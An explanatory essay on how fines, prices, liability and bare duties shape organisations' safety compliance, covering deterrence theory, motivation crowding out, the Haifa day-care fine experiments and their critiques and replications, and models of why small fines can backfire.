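# How fines and liability change organisations' safety behaviour compared with duties

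## What separates a duty, a fine, a price and a liability

A government can make an organisation take care by requiring a precaution (a duty), punishing organisations that skip it (a fine), charging them for skipping it (a price), or making them pay for any harm that follows (liability). Much of the economics of law treats the last three alike, as costs attached to a careless choice. Legal scholars have more often started from the obligation and seen the payment as a way of enforcing it. Since about 2000, experiments have added evidence that a payment can weaken people's own reasons for obeying a rule, which is a possible drawback of turning a safety obligation into a penalty.

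Take a company that makes batteries for electric bicycles and has a new model ready to ship. A fire-safety test would take 90 days, and the test and the delay together would cost the company $10 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Suppose first that the law requires the test and attaches no payment to skipping it. The managers then have a duty. A duty is a requirement to do something, or not to do it, that nobody can satisfy by paying for a breach. The test costs $10 million, but that does not affect whether they may ship without it. If they do, they have broken the law and must still carry out the test afterwards.

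The government could add a fine, which is money owed to an authority for breaking a rule. Statutes often call it a civil penalty. If the fine for shipping untested batteries is $30 million and inspectors catch one offender in five, the expected penalty is $6 million, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

The government could instead sell exemptions, letting any company ship without testing if it pays a $6 million fee. The fee is a price because it is money owed for something the law permits.

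Or it could drop the testing rule and rely on liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm one causes to others. Suppose that skipping the test adds two percentage points to the chance of a defect, and that the defect would cause $300 million in fire damage to other people's property. The company's expected cost of skipping the test is again $6 million, provided that the victims can prove their case and the company can pay.

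The sums are deliberately equal, so a manager who looks only at money would ship untested under the fine, the fee or the damages, and would come out $4 million ahead on average. Under the bare duty the same manager would ship and keep the whole $10 million, so a bare duty can work only through other motives, such as conscience, professional habit or concern for the company's reputation. Although the three payments all average $6 million, they differ in other ways. The fine, unlike the fee, is paid for doing something wrong. Liability gives managers a reason to find out how dangerous their battery is, because a safer battery means lower damages. The fine doesn't, since it is the same even for a battery that would never have caught fire.

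### Paying for what is permitted, and punishment for what is forbidden

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law professor Robert Cooter tried to combine the economists' and lawyers' views in one theory. He defined a sanction as a penalty for doing what the law forbids and a price as a payment for doing what it permits. According to a 1985 digest of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, he advised officials to use prices to make people take account of the costs their acts impose on others, and sanctions "to deter people from doing what is wrong". He thought lawyers overlooked how badly officials run an economy by giving orders, while economists overlooked that some misbehaviour should not be permitted at any price.

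Cooter's main argument, which needs no theory of conscience, is that a sanction makes costs jump at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. If the law requires 90 days of testing, a battery company that stops after 89 faces the full fine, whereas under a fee for each day skipped it would owe one day's fee.

Cooter derived two different patterns of response from this jump. A typical sanction is more than large enough to deter most people, so few are close to indifferent between breaking the rule and keeping it. Raising the fine or the number of inspections by a tenth therefore changes hardly anyone's behaviour, whereas raising the required testing from 90 days to 100 leads most companies to test for longer. Under a fee, many companies weigh each further day of testing against the charge for skipping it, so even a modest change in the fee alters what some of them do. In economists'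 terms, behaviour is more elastic with respect to prices than to sanctions.

The prediction depends on the sanction being large enough. In the battery example it is too small, because the expected penalty of $6 million is less than the gain of $10 million. If other companies in the trade would gain between $2 million and $15 million by skipping the test, the expected penalty falls within that range, and raising it slightly will lead some of them to run the test, just as raising a fee would. A fine can therefore behave like a price because it is small or because inspectors seldom collect it, even if managers' views of right and wrong don't change.

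Cooter also recommended choosing between the two instruments according to what officials can find out. He favoured a sanction where they know roughly how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and a price where they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. By this reasoning, a regulator who is confident that a 90-day test is worth its cost, but does not know how many fires any one battery model would cause, should require the test and punish those who skip it.

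Liability falls on both sides of Cooter's distinction. He classed strict liability as a price, because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He classed negligence as a sanction, because a company pays only if it took less care than the law demands. If courts regard the 90-day test as reasonable care, a battery company that ran it may owe nothing under negligence for fires it would have to pay for under strict liability. Its costs under negligence would then jump at the 90-day threshold, as they would under a fine. For doubtful cases, Cooter suggested looking at what makes the payment vary. A price usually rises with the harm, whatever the payer's state of mind, while a sanction is usually heavier for deliberate wrongs and need not rise with the harm.

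Some scholars doubt that the distinction holds in practice. O'Malley, in *Fines, Risks and Damages*, argues that both fines and damages "work literally as prices". Insurers pay most damages and recover the cost through premiums, which businesses then pass on to their customers. Authorities increasingly set fines by a fixed tariff, and anyone may legally pay them. The argument fits traffic tickets, which make up the vast bulk of all fines, very well. It fits less well where a regulator can also order a company to stop selling, because the company cannot then pay to carry on. By Cooter's criteria, the fixed tariff is part price and part sanction. It ignores the driver's state of mind, as a price does, and the harm done, as many sanctions do. Whether people treat a given fine as a price has to be established by observation, not from its legal label.

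### Becker's condition and what it holds fixed

Deterrence is the reduction of a behaviour through the prospect of a penalty. The standard economic account of it comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, an essay of 1968 that the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted in 1974. Becker set aside the idea that offenders are a special kind of person. He assumed that somebody commits an offence when the utility they expect from it (the value they place on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is) exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

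EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, p is the probability of conviction and f is the punishment in money terms. With probability p the offender keeps Y less the fine, and otherwise keeps all of it. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, and so cares only about the average result, the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Let b stand for the gain from the offence over the best lawful alternative, and the condition becomes

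violate if b > p × f

(Becker's essay uses the letter b for something else, so this shorthand does not appear there in the same form.)

For the battery company, b is $10 million, p is 0.2 and f is $30 million. The expected penalty is $6 million, which is less than b, so the company ships without testing. The government could change that decision by raising the fine above $50 million or by catching more than one in three offenders, with the other unchanged. Doubling either the fine or the probability would be enough, since each brings the expected penalty to $12 million.

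Doubling the fine and doubling the inspections deter a company equally only if it is indifferent to risk. Doubling the fine creates a one-in-five chance of losing $60 million, while doubling the inspections creates a two-in-five chance of losing $30 million. A cautious company would be more deterred by the larger fine. Becker noted that people with judicial experience widely believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. He pointed out that, in his model, this belief implies that offenders like risk.

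The model also explains why economists favour fines. Catching offenders takes the time of police, judges and juries. A fine only transfers money, so Becker put its cost to society at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *The Implications of Allowing Companies to Police Themselves*, Kentaro Asai and Tatsuhiko Inatani describe the preference for fines over costlier punishments such as prison as the standard recommendation of this literature. Very large fines are a problem when the offender cannot pay them, but the more basic problem is what the model holds constant.

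Becker allowed for conscience. He made the number of offences depend on p, f and a third variable, u, a "portmanteau variable" for every other influence. It includes a person's income from lawful work and their willingness to commit an illegal act, and he remarked that an increase in law-abidingness would reduce offences. But he held u constant when he worked out the effect of a larger fine, which assumes that the fine changes what the offence costs but not the person's attitude to it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) includes this assumption in its statement of the deterrence hypothesis, which concerns a penalty "that leaves everything else unchanged", and reports that late pick-ups rose at a group of day-care centres after a fine was introduced.

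### Full and partial crowding out

Crowding out occurs when a monetary incentive weakens a moral or social motive. Frey and Jegen's (2000) survey of the evidence, *Motivation Crowding Theory*, describes how payments and punishments may undermine a person's intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) or, under other conditions, strengthen it.

Becker's condition can be extended to include a moral cost, m, equal to the smallest gain that would tempt the managers to skip the test if nobody could punish them. They then violate the rule if b > m + pf. Suppose there are 100 battery companies, their gains from skipping the test are spread evenly between zero and $20 million, and m starts at $8 million for all of them. Without a fine, the 60 companies with more than $8 million to gain skip the test. The government then introduces the fine from the earlier example, with its expected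 penalty of $6 million. How many companies still skip the test depends on whether the fine changes m.

| Situation | Moral cost ($m) | Expected penalty ($m) | Gain needed to tempt a company ($m) | Companies that skip the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 8 | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| Fine, motive unchanged | 8 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Fine, partial crowding out | 4 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| Fine, full crowding out | 1 | 6 | 7 | 65 |
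| Fine, motive strengthened | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |

Crowding out is partial when the fine still reduces violations, but by less than it would have if the motive had stayed intact. Here they fall from 60 to 50 instead of to 30. Crowding out is full when violations increase, as in the row with 65. This happens when the moral cost falls by more than the expected penalty adds.

People often confuse fines that do harm with fines that work less well than predicted. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found crowding out to be common, but the finding covers incentives that were "counterproductive or less effective than would be predicted" for entirely self-interested people. Only the counterproductive ones do harm. If a regulator abolished the fine in the third row of the table because it crowded out good motives, ten more companies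 might skip the test.

The partial form is also much harder to detect. Anyone who counts violations before and after a fine will notice a rise from 60 to 65. But a fall from 60 to 50 looks like success unless the researcher has an independent estimate of the 30 violations expected with motives intact, either from a model or from a comparison group whose motives the fine did not affect. If fines do weaken motives, Becker's figure of about zero for their social cost is too low, because inspectors and courts now have to enforce some of the compliance that people used to give voluntarily.

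### When a fine backs a duty

Pure prices and bare duties are both fairly rare in safety law. Most statutes set out what an employer or manufacturer must do and fix a penalty for not doing it, and the recent laws that penalise AI developers for breaking safety commitments follow the same pattern. In the terms used above, the duty supplies m and the fine supplies pf. Legislators count on the two adding up, so it matters how far the fine changes m.

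In this model, a fine can at most remove the whole $8 million moral cost, so an expected penalty above $8 million cannot backfire. A fine can backfire where managers already have a strong moral motive and the fine is small or rarely collected. Where managers never took the duty seriously, m is close to zero and the fine has almost nothing to crowd out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that well-designed fines and subsidies can minimise crowding out and may even make the money and the motive reinforce each other.

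In a company, m stands for the scruples of individual engineers, safety officers and executives, while the fine usually comes out of the company's account. An engineer who would never have signed off an untested battery may feel differently once the finance department has entered the expected penalty as a cost of the launch. The engineer may also never hear about the fine.

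## The day-care experiments and attempts to repeat them

The best-known evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes comes from an experiment on parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran it between January and June 1998 at ten private centres in the same part of the city.

The centres closed at 16:00. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Parents rarely came after 16:30. For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of NIS 10 (ten new Israeli shekels, then about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres served as controls.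 The fined centres added the fine to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed behind. At the start of week 17, these centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting late pick-ups for another four weeks.

The NIS 10 fine was small compared with other penalties in Israel at the time, such as NIS 75 for a parking ticket and NIS 1,000 for driving through a red light. It was also less than 1 per cent of the centres' monthly fee of NIS 1,400. But it was larger relative to the hourly price of childcare. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so NIS 10 would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. The centres' fee, spread over a five-day week of eight and a half hours a day, works out at less than NIS 8 an hour, so a parent who came at 16:30 paid more than twice the ordinary rate for that half-hour. The fine was flat,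 however, so a parent who had already missed 16:10 paid nothing extra for arriving another quarter of an hour later.

Gneezy and Rustichini published the figures for every centre. Averaging them gives the number of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
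| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled in the fined centres, rising by 8.4 per centre per week, and fell by 0.8 in the control centres. The difference between these changes gives an estimated effect of about 9.2 extra late pick-ups per centre per week. Comparing with the control centres helps separate the effect of the fine from changes that might have happened anyway. For example, parents may grow more relaxed about closing time as they get to know the teachers, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count that as an effect of the fine.

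Each centre had about 34 children, and so roughly 170 pick-ups a week. Parents were late for about one pick-up in 20 before the fine and about one in ten during it.

The increase also took a few weeks to appear. In week 5, just after the notice went up, the fined centres averaged 6.5 late pick-ups, fewer than before, though the control centres also dipped that week. By week 8 the fined centres averaged 17.2.

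Gneezy and Rustichini do not state whether their count of late parents included those who came between 16:00 and 16:10, who owed no fine. If it did, part of the increase may have come from parents who read the notice as permission to be ten minutes late.

### How much ten centres can establish

The ten centres had 337 children, but the number of independent observations is closer to ten because Gneezy and Rustichini assigned the fine to whole centres. Parents at the same centre read the same notice, deal with the same staff and see who else is late, so if a few families start coming at 16:20, others may follow.

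The effect is large enough to see with only ten centres. Late pick-ups rose by at least five a week in all six fined centres, while the largest rise in any control centre was less than one. There are 210 ways to choose six centres out of ten, so if the fine had made no difference, a random draw would have had a 1 in 210 chance, or about 0.5 per cent, of picking exactly the six with the largest increases. Gneezy and Rustichini reported much smaller probabilities, but they compared blocks of weeks within the six fined centres, which treats 120 weekly counts as largely separate pieces of evidence.

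Ten centres are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The study tested only one level of fine in one neighbourhood, so it does not show what a fine of NIS 50 would have done. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They started with twelve centres but left out two with incomplete records, and did not state whether those two had been in the fined group. This exclusion matters because it removed a sixth of the data.

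### Rubinstein's objections and the follow-up study

In a critique of behavioural economics published as *Discussion of “Behavioral Economics”* (2006), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment had happened as described. In passages that the economics blog Econlib had reproduced in October 2005, he called Israel a country "where rules are rarely enforced" and said he had therefore wanted to know how the researchers collected their data. He reported that there had been "no attempt to control the accuracy" of the research assistants' records, and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. He blamed the journal's referees for trusting authors too readily, the economists who had publicised the result without examining it, and himself for not publishing a comment.

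He had some reason to complain that people didn't read the article carefully. In the summary he quoted, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer wrongly states that the centres charged parents for each minute they were late.

Inaccurate records would distort the results most if the fine itself changed how staff kept them. Once centres charged for lateness, staff had to note every late arrival for the monthly bill. If they had been less careful before, the counts would rise in the fined centres even if parents' behaviour had not changed. This probably isn't the whole explanation. According to Gneezy and Rustichini, centres commonly wrote down the names of late parents anyway, and the counts stayed high for four weeks after the fine ended. But an independent check on the records could have ruled out this kind of error.

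*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) answered some of this. It again used ten centres, with a NIS 10 fine in six and four as controls, over 18 weeks, but this time it recorded each family's lateness as well as each centre's total. Gneezy and Rustichini made several changes that Rubinstein had suggested, and most notably the managers agreed to let him phone them and ask about the study. They also addressed his doubts about enforcement. The centres belonged to a private association that recommended either no fine or a fine of NIS 10, so the fine was an ordinary option for managers rather than the researchers' invention. One of the two researchers also interviewed parents at random, who confirmed that the centres did collect the money at the end of the month.

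The main result was the same. Lateness did not change significantly in the control centres, but it rose in the six fined centres and stayed high after the fine ended. It also rose significantly further there once the fine was removed, whereas the equivalent rise in the 1998 data was not statistically significant.

In the family records, families who were often late at the start tended to be late throughout, with or without a fine, and those in the fined centres increased their lateness the most. If they had only been having a bad month at the start, their lateness would have fallen back towards the average. The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that the fine increased lateness mainly by removing punctual parents' scruples about being late, although habitual latecomers presumably had the most to gain from coming later.

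The follow-up does not resolve Rubinstein's central complaint. It is a short, unpublished draft that gives the start of the fine as week 4 in one sentence and implies week 5 in another. Gneezy and Rustichini did not report whether Rubinstein phoned the managers or what he learned, and they described no independent check on the records. The managers may not have been the right people to ask. In the 1998 centres they left at one in the afternoon and put their assistants in charge, so the teachers would have seen late pick-ups but the managers normally would not. Using a second set of centres makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance in which centres got the fine, but it does little to address a weakness in record-keeping that both studies may share.

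### A survey replication and a later field test

In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tested the result by survey, twenty years after the original article. They recruited respondents through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a written version of the day-care situation. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms, and asked how the respondent would behave. They also asked how much various reasons mattered to the decision, to test Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations, such as that a fine shows parents the worst that can happen or turns a favour into a service for sale. In a parallel survey, they asked the same kind of question about reporting income for tax.

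Neither survey reproduced any of the main Haifa findings. The fines reduced the misconduct that respondents anticipated, and respondents expected other people to react as they did. When the fine ended, they returned to their original answers, whereas the Haifa parents had kept arriving late. Respondents' answers about their reasons also gave little support to the proposed explanations. Fines barely weakened their social motives, even though the same respondents reacted to the measure based on social norms.

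This is weaker evidence against the Haifa result than it may seem, because Metcalf and colleagues measured anticipated lateness, and people may not foresee how a fine will change their attitude to being late. In Haifa the increase built up over about a month and was not visible in the first week. Someone who answers a survey in one sitting is in much the same position as a parent who has just read the notice and has not yet been late, paid NIS 10 and found that nothing else happens. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledged that a survey is not a field experiment and called for more research on when the effect arises.

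A later experiment on punctuality did observe real behaviour. Chen, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2021), in *When a Nudge Is (Not) Enough*, recruited students at the University of Exeter for online sessions at 9am on two consecutive days, and 739 students completed both. The students did not know that the researchers were studying their arrival times. Before the second session, some students learned that they would earn money for being on time, others that they would pay a penalty for being late, and the rest heard about neither. The researchers also told some students, truthfully, either that most of the people they would interact with had been punctual the day before or that most had not.

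Financial incentives improved punctuality, while telling students about other people's behaviour had little effect. The incentives affected students whether or not they had been punctual on the first day. Chen and colleagues then repeated the design with non-students playing a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Incentives increased cooperation there too.

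The contrast with Haifa may come from how people behaved before any money was involved. The Exeter students valued punctuality and believed that others did too, yet only a minority were on time on the first day. In Haifa, parents were on time for about 95 per cent of pick-ups before the fine. Money therefore had much less existing motivation to crowd out among the students. Lateness in Haifa also kept one teacher, whom the parents knew, from going home, whereas Chen and colleagues described the harm from lateness in their experiment as diffuse.

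### How often incentives backfire

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes counted both partial and full crowding out, so their survey is not evidence that results like the one in Haifa are common.

A decade later, Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson (2022), in *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, described the literature as inconclusive. They cited experiments in which fines reduced cooperation, and two cases in which a fine increased the behaviour it punished, late pick-ups in Haifa and longer hospital stays. They also cited studies that found no crowding out, including some in which rewards increased blood donations. The idea of crowding out began with Richard Titmuss's suggestion that paying blood donors might put them off. One field experiment later found this effect in women but not in men.

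Wollbrant and colleagues found a possible reason for the disagreement in their own data. When Sweden's central bank withdrew the half-krona coin in 2010, producers gradually replaced drinks cans carrying a deposit of half a krona (about 7 US cents) with cans carrying a deposit of one krona (about 14 cents). The researchers followed recycling at 485 shops for 42 months as the average deposit rose. People returned more cans until the average reached about 0.7 kronor, then fewer until about 0.85, then more again. The dip was deeper where more people voted for the Green Party, which the researchers used as a sign of environmental motivation. At the average level of Green support, the dip was 1,093 cans per shop per month, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent of what a shop took in.

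The deposit is a reward, so the study is only indirect evidence about fines. The deposit also rose everywhere over the same few years, so other changes in that period could have contributed to the dip. But if motives do respond in this way, a researcher comparing two payment levels could find that money works or that it backfires, depending on which levels they choose. Gneezy and Rustichini had seen something similar when they paid people to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Participants offered NIS 0.10 per correct answer on top of a flat fee for taking part did worse than those offered only the flat fee.

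Even a complete count of published experiments would not show how often fines backfire in ordinary use, because researchers who study crowding out tend to look for it where they expect a strong moral motive, and they often test small payments. Rubinstein also suspected that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results too uncritically. If he is right, fines that backfired are overrepresented in the literature.

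## How a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes

A fine can increase violations only if it weakens another reason to comply by more than the expected penalty adds. Economists and psychologists have suggested several such reasons. Before the fine, people may have feared something worse, seen the choice as a moral one, wanted to look principled, or felt goodwill towards the person who now threatens them with a penalty. Weakening any of these could explain the extra late pick-ups in Haifa, but the effect of raising or removing the fine should depend on which reason it had weakened.

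### Learning the worst that can happen

Gneezy and Rustichini offered one explanation based on the penalty parents expected rather than on conscience. The parents' contract had no terms on lateness, so they had to guess the consequences. An occasional delay seemed safe, but a parent who came late too often might provoke the owner into a serious response, such as refusing to keep the child. The notice on the board replaced this vague threat with a fine of NIS 10.

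Gneezy and Rustichini turned the idea into a game between one owner and a group of parents. The owner is either severe or mild, with equal probability, and the parents don't know which. A severe owner can expel a child, while a mild one can only charge a fine. Either can also do nothing, which is free, whereas acting carries a one-off cost. In each period the owner moves first and the parents then choose how late to be. A parent's payoff is

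(v − f) × delay

where v is the value of each unit of delay and f is the fine on it, which is zero if the owner charges nothing. The model assumes that v is larger than f. The owner loses from every delay, and an expulsion ends the game at a heavy cost to the parents.

The game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) in which every parent is slightly late, by a delay d* that leaves either type of owner indifferent between tolerating it and bearing the cost of acting. If a parent comes later than d*, a severe owner will expel, because otherwise the parents would conclude that she was mild and come much later from then on. A mild owner can't expel, and the parents are about to find that out, so she charges the fine to recover part of her loss. Parents don't come later than d* because they would face an even chance of expulsion.

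Suppose the owner charges a fine although nobody has gone beyond d*. A severe owner would have used expulsion, so the parents infer that this one is mild and that the fine is the worst she can do. Because v exceeds f, each further unit of delay is worth more to them than it costs, and they choose the longest delay available. If she later withdraws the fine, they still know that she is mild and stay just as late. The game therefore reproduces the low initial lateness, the rise after the fine is introduced and the continued lateness after it is withdrawn, while assuming that parents are entirely selfish.

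In this model, raising the fine makes no difference until it exceeds v, when lateness stops completely. Real parents differ in how much they value their time, so a rising fine would presumably deter them a few at a time.

The game fits the Haifa data imperfectly. Parents in the game jump straight to the maximum delay, whereas lateness in Haifa took several weeks to build up. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents tested the centre's reaction little by little, which is reasonable but is not part of the formal game. A mild owner in the game would also never introduce a fine unprovoked, because doing so would reveal that she is mild. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that they, not the owners, decided on the fine in Haifa. This doesn't rule out the game's explanation, because the manager signed the notice and parents had no reason to suspect an experiment.

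This explanation depends on the contract not specifying what would happen to parents who were repeatedly late. If parents had known from the start that repeated lateness led to expulsion, adding a fine would not have reassured them. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centres announce a late fee at the start of the year and that few parents there seem to be late, though they had not measured this. The American fees are also much larger for a typical delay and increase with its length, so they may simply deter lateness more.

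### From an ethical decision to a business one

A fine may also change what kind of decision people think they are making, which psychologists call the decision frame. Weber, Kopelman and Messick suggest in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* that people facing a conflict between their own interest and the group's ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this one. On this view, a parent who sees being late as keeping a kind teacher from going home would apologise and try to do better, but would see no need to do either if the fine made it seem like buying half an hour of childcare.

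Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation for the increase in late parents in Haifa relies on social norms. One is that people should accept free help with restraint but may buy as much of a service as they like. That alone doesn't explain the increase, because the notice called the NIS 10 a fine. They therefore added the norm that gave their article its title, "A fine is a price". Parents who accepted both norms could come late without guilt or shame.

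Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick tested how a sanction changes the way people frame a decision in three studies, published in 1999 as *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Participants played managers in an industry whose plants gave off toxic gas. The manufacturers had agreed among themselves to run expensive equipment that cleaned their emissions, so each could save money by cheating as long as the others didn't. Some participants learned that a firm caught cheating would pay a small fine and that inspections were unlikely. Others were not told of any sanction.

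Participants who faced the weak sanction cooperated less than those who faced none. They were also more inclined to see the choice as a business decision, while participants without a sanction tended to see it as an ethical one. Tenbrunsel and Messick concluded that a sanction first influences which kind of decision people think they are making, and people then judge their options by the standards of that kind. In a business decision, the size of the fine and the chance of inspection matter a great deal, so a small fine with little chance of inspection gives people little reason to cooperate.

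The studies are closer to corporate safety than the day-care experiments, because the participants made decisions about pollution on behalf of a firm. But they were playing a role and had no real plant, colleagues or neighbours. When they said what kind of decision it was, they may also have been partly justifying their choice.

Fines may backfire because they lead people to treat a decision as a business matter rather than an ethical one. If so, raising a fine should improve compliance without restoring the ethical view, because people who are already weighing costs respond to a higher one. Removing the fine should restore the ethical view if people think in business terms only while a fine is in place. But if they have grown used to thinking of lateness as something they buy, they will see it as free once the fine is gone.

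### Looking principled

Many people obey rules partly because they want others to think well of them. Paying them to obey makes it harder to earn that good opinion, because observers can no longer tell whether they acted on principle or for the money. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models this problem. People in the model differ in how much they care about a good cause and about money, and nobody can observe either trait directly. Everyone wants to look public-spirited and, in the full version of the model, also wants to avoid looking greedy.

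Bénabou and Tirole treat rewards and fines alike. A fine of $5 for each hour of safety work left undone gives the same incentive as a reward of $5 for each hour done, and it makes people's motives just as hard to judge. Without a reward or fine, doing the work is good evidence that someone cares about safety. With either one, some people do the work only to earn the reward or avoid the fine, so doing it is weaker evidence of character. A few public-spirited people may then stop doing it.

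In a simplified version, the two traits are unrelated and nobody worries about looking greedy. With effort and money measured in convenient units, the average effort is

A + y + R / (1 + θ²y²)

Here A is the average concern for the cause, and y is the payment, or the fine avoided, for each unit of effort. R measures how much people care about looking public-spirited, and θ is the spread in people's concern for money divided by the spread in their concern for the cause. The higher θ is, the more a payment obscures how much someone cares about the cause.

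With the invented values A = 4, R = 20 and θ = 0.2, average effort without a payment is 24, of which 20 comes from the wish to look good. A payment of 5 adds 5 units of effort directly but halves the effort that comes from this wish to 10, so the total falls to 19. It falls to 18 at a payment of 10, then rises to 21 at 15 and just over 25 at 20. At a payment of 20, the wish to look good accounts for little more than one unit, and people are working mostly for the money.

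With these values, a very small payment raises effort slightly, to 24.2 at y = 1, before effort starts to fall as the payment grows. Returns of Swedish drinks cans followed a similar pattern as the deposit rose. Bénabou and Tirole show that the initial rise can disappear if people also mind looking greedy. When observers are much less sure of a person's greed than of that person's concern for the cause, even a tiny payment can sharply reduce effort, because accepting it, or complying to avoid a trivial fine, looks petty.

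They also found support in the 238-person experiment on joining a blood-donor programme that detected crowding out in women but not in men. Without payment, 52 per cent of the women were willing to join. Offering them about $7 cut this to 30 per cent, and letting them pass the money on to a cancer charity brought it back to 53. For men the figures were 28, 37 and 33 per cent, and the rise from 28 to 37 was not statistically significant. Giving the money away lets a donor show that it was not the motive, so the recovery among women fits the model. But the model explains the difference between the sexes only if women care more about appearing compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole assumed and the experiment did not measure. The charity option may also have made the choice feel like an ethical one again, in which case the decision frame would explain the recovery equally well.

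The image at stake can also be a person's image of himself. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did more easily than why they did it, and so judge their own character partly from past behaviour. A parent who has always been punctual may take some pride in it. Once the fine has been in place for a few months, he may wonder whether he came on time only to avoid paying NIS 10.

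On this account, raising a fine increases the behaviour it punishes over some range and reduces it beyond that. Removing the fine should bring the old behaviour back, because compliance is once again evidence of good character. In Haifa, the lateness continued after the fine was removed, which counts against concern for image as the whole explanation there.

### Taking control as a sign of distrust

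The last explanation concerns what people infer about others' opinion of them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment on this with pairs of participants. One member of each pair, the agent, decided how much to give up to benefit the other, the principal. The principal could first impose a minimum. This should help the principal, because selfish agents would otherwise give nothing.

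Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum than when he or she left them free. When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about the minimum, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their choice.

Nobody was fined for breaking the rule, so this is good evidence about control but only indirect evidence about fines. Bénabou and Tirole cite more direct evidence from experiments on labour contracts by Ernst Fehr and colleagues, in which participants put in less effort under a contract that specified fines for inadequate performance than under one that did not.

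When a fine signals distrust, people learn something about whoever imposed it, as parents do in the day-care game. But they learn that this person thinks badly of them, whereas the parents learn that the owner is weak, so a larger fine should have a different effect. It might deepen the insult, and compliance could keep falling until the money outweighs the resentment. Withdrawing the fine may not help much either, because an employer can cancel a penalty without saying that the suspicion was unfounded.

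The effect of a fine should also depend a good deal on who chose it and for whom. A manager who singles out one team for fines is plainly expressing a view of that team, whereas a legislature that sets the same fine for a whole industry is expressing much less about any one company. That company's staff may even welcome a rule that binds less careful competitors.

### When the losses exceed the fine

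All four explanations fit into an extension of the condition for violating a rule. Let m be the moral cost of a violation, as before, now including any loss of image and any goodwill towards the person who made the rule. Let r be the value people place on avoiding consequences that nobody has spelled out, such as expulsion or an angry confrontation. Without a fine, someone violates the rule if the gain exceeds m + r. With one, the gain has to exceed m + r + pf, but the fine may have lowered both m and r. It backfires if

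pf < (loss in m) + (loss in r)

Suppose 100 people could gain from breaking a rule, and that their gains are spread evenly between zero and $25. Before the fine, each has a moral cost of $15 and fears unspecified consequences worth $5, so only the 20 people with more than $20 to gain break the rule. The authority then introduces a fine of $10 that nobody can escape. The moral cost drops to $3, and the fear disappears because everyone now knows the worst. (The numbers are invented.)

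| Situation | Moral cost ($) | Feared consequences ($) | Expected penalty ($) | Total deterrence ($) | People who break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Certain fine of $10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 48 |
| Certain fine of $17 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine removed, motives stay low | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 88 |
| Fine removed, moral cost recovers | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 40 |

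The fine adds $10 of deterrence but removes $17 of existing deterrence, so the total falls from $20 to $13 and violations more than double. A $17 fine on every offender would return violations to their original level. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to be $34.

The $17 figure holds only if a larger fine does not reduce the moral cost further. Even if it eliminated the remaining $3, an expected penalty above $20 would still reduce violations.

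This helps to explain why payments backfire mostly when they are small. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, note that most earlier studies found a negative net effect only when the incentive was small. Their own experiment is partly an exception, because it concerned other people's anger.

Fuster and Meier put 136 participants, mostly Harvard undergraduates, into groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 units of money and could contribute some of it to a group project. Contributing a unit cost a member 0.6 units after their own share of the returns, and gave the other three members 1.2 units between them. In the second half of the session, members could also punish one another by paying one unit to take three from someone else. In some groups but not others, each unit contributed also earned a lottery ticket with an expected value of 0.2 units, which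 cut the cost of contributing by a third.

The tickets raised contributions substantially when members could not punish each other, but not when they could. In the groups with tickets, members punished free riders less harshly, and free riders responded less to each punishment. Fuster and Meier suggest that contributors were less angry because they had received tickets and the free riders had not, and that free riders felt they had already been penalised by missing out.

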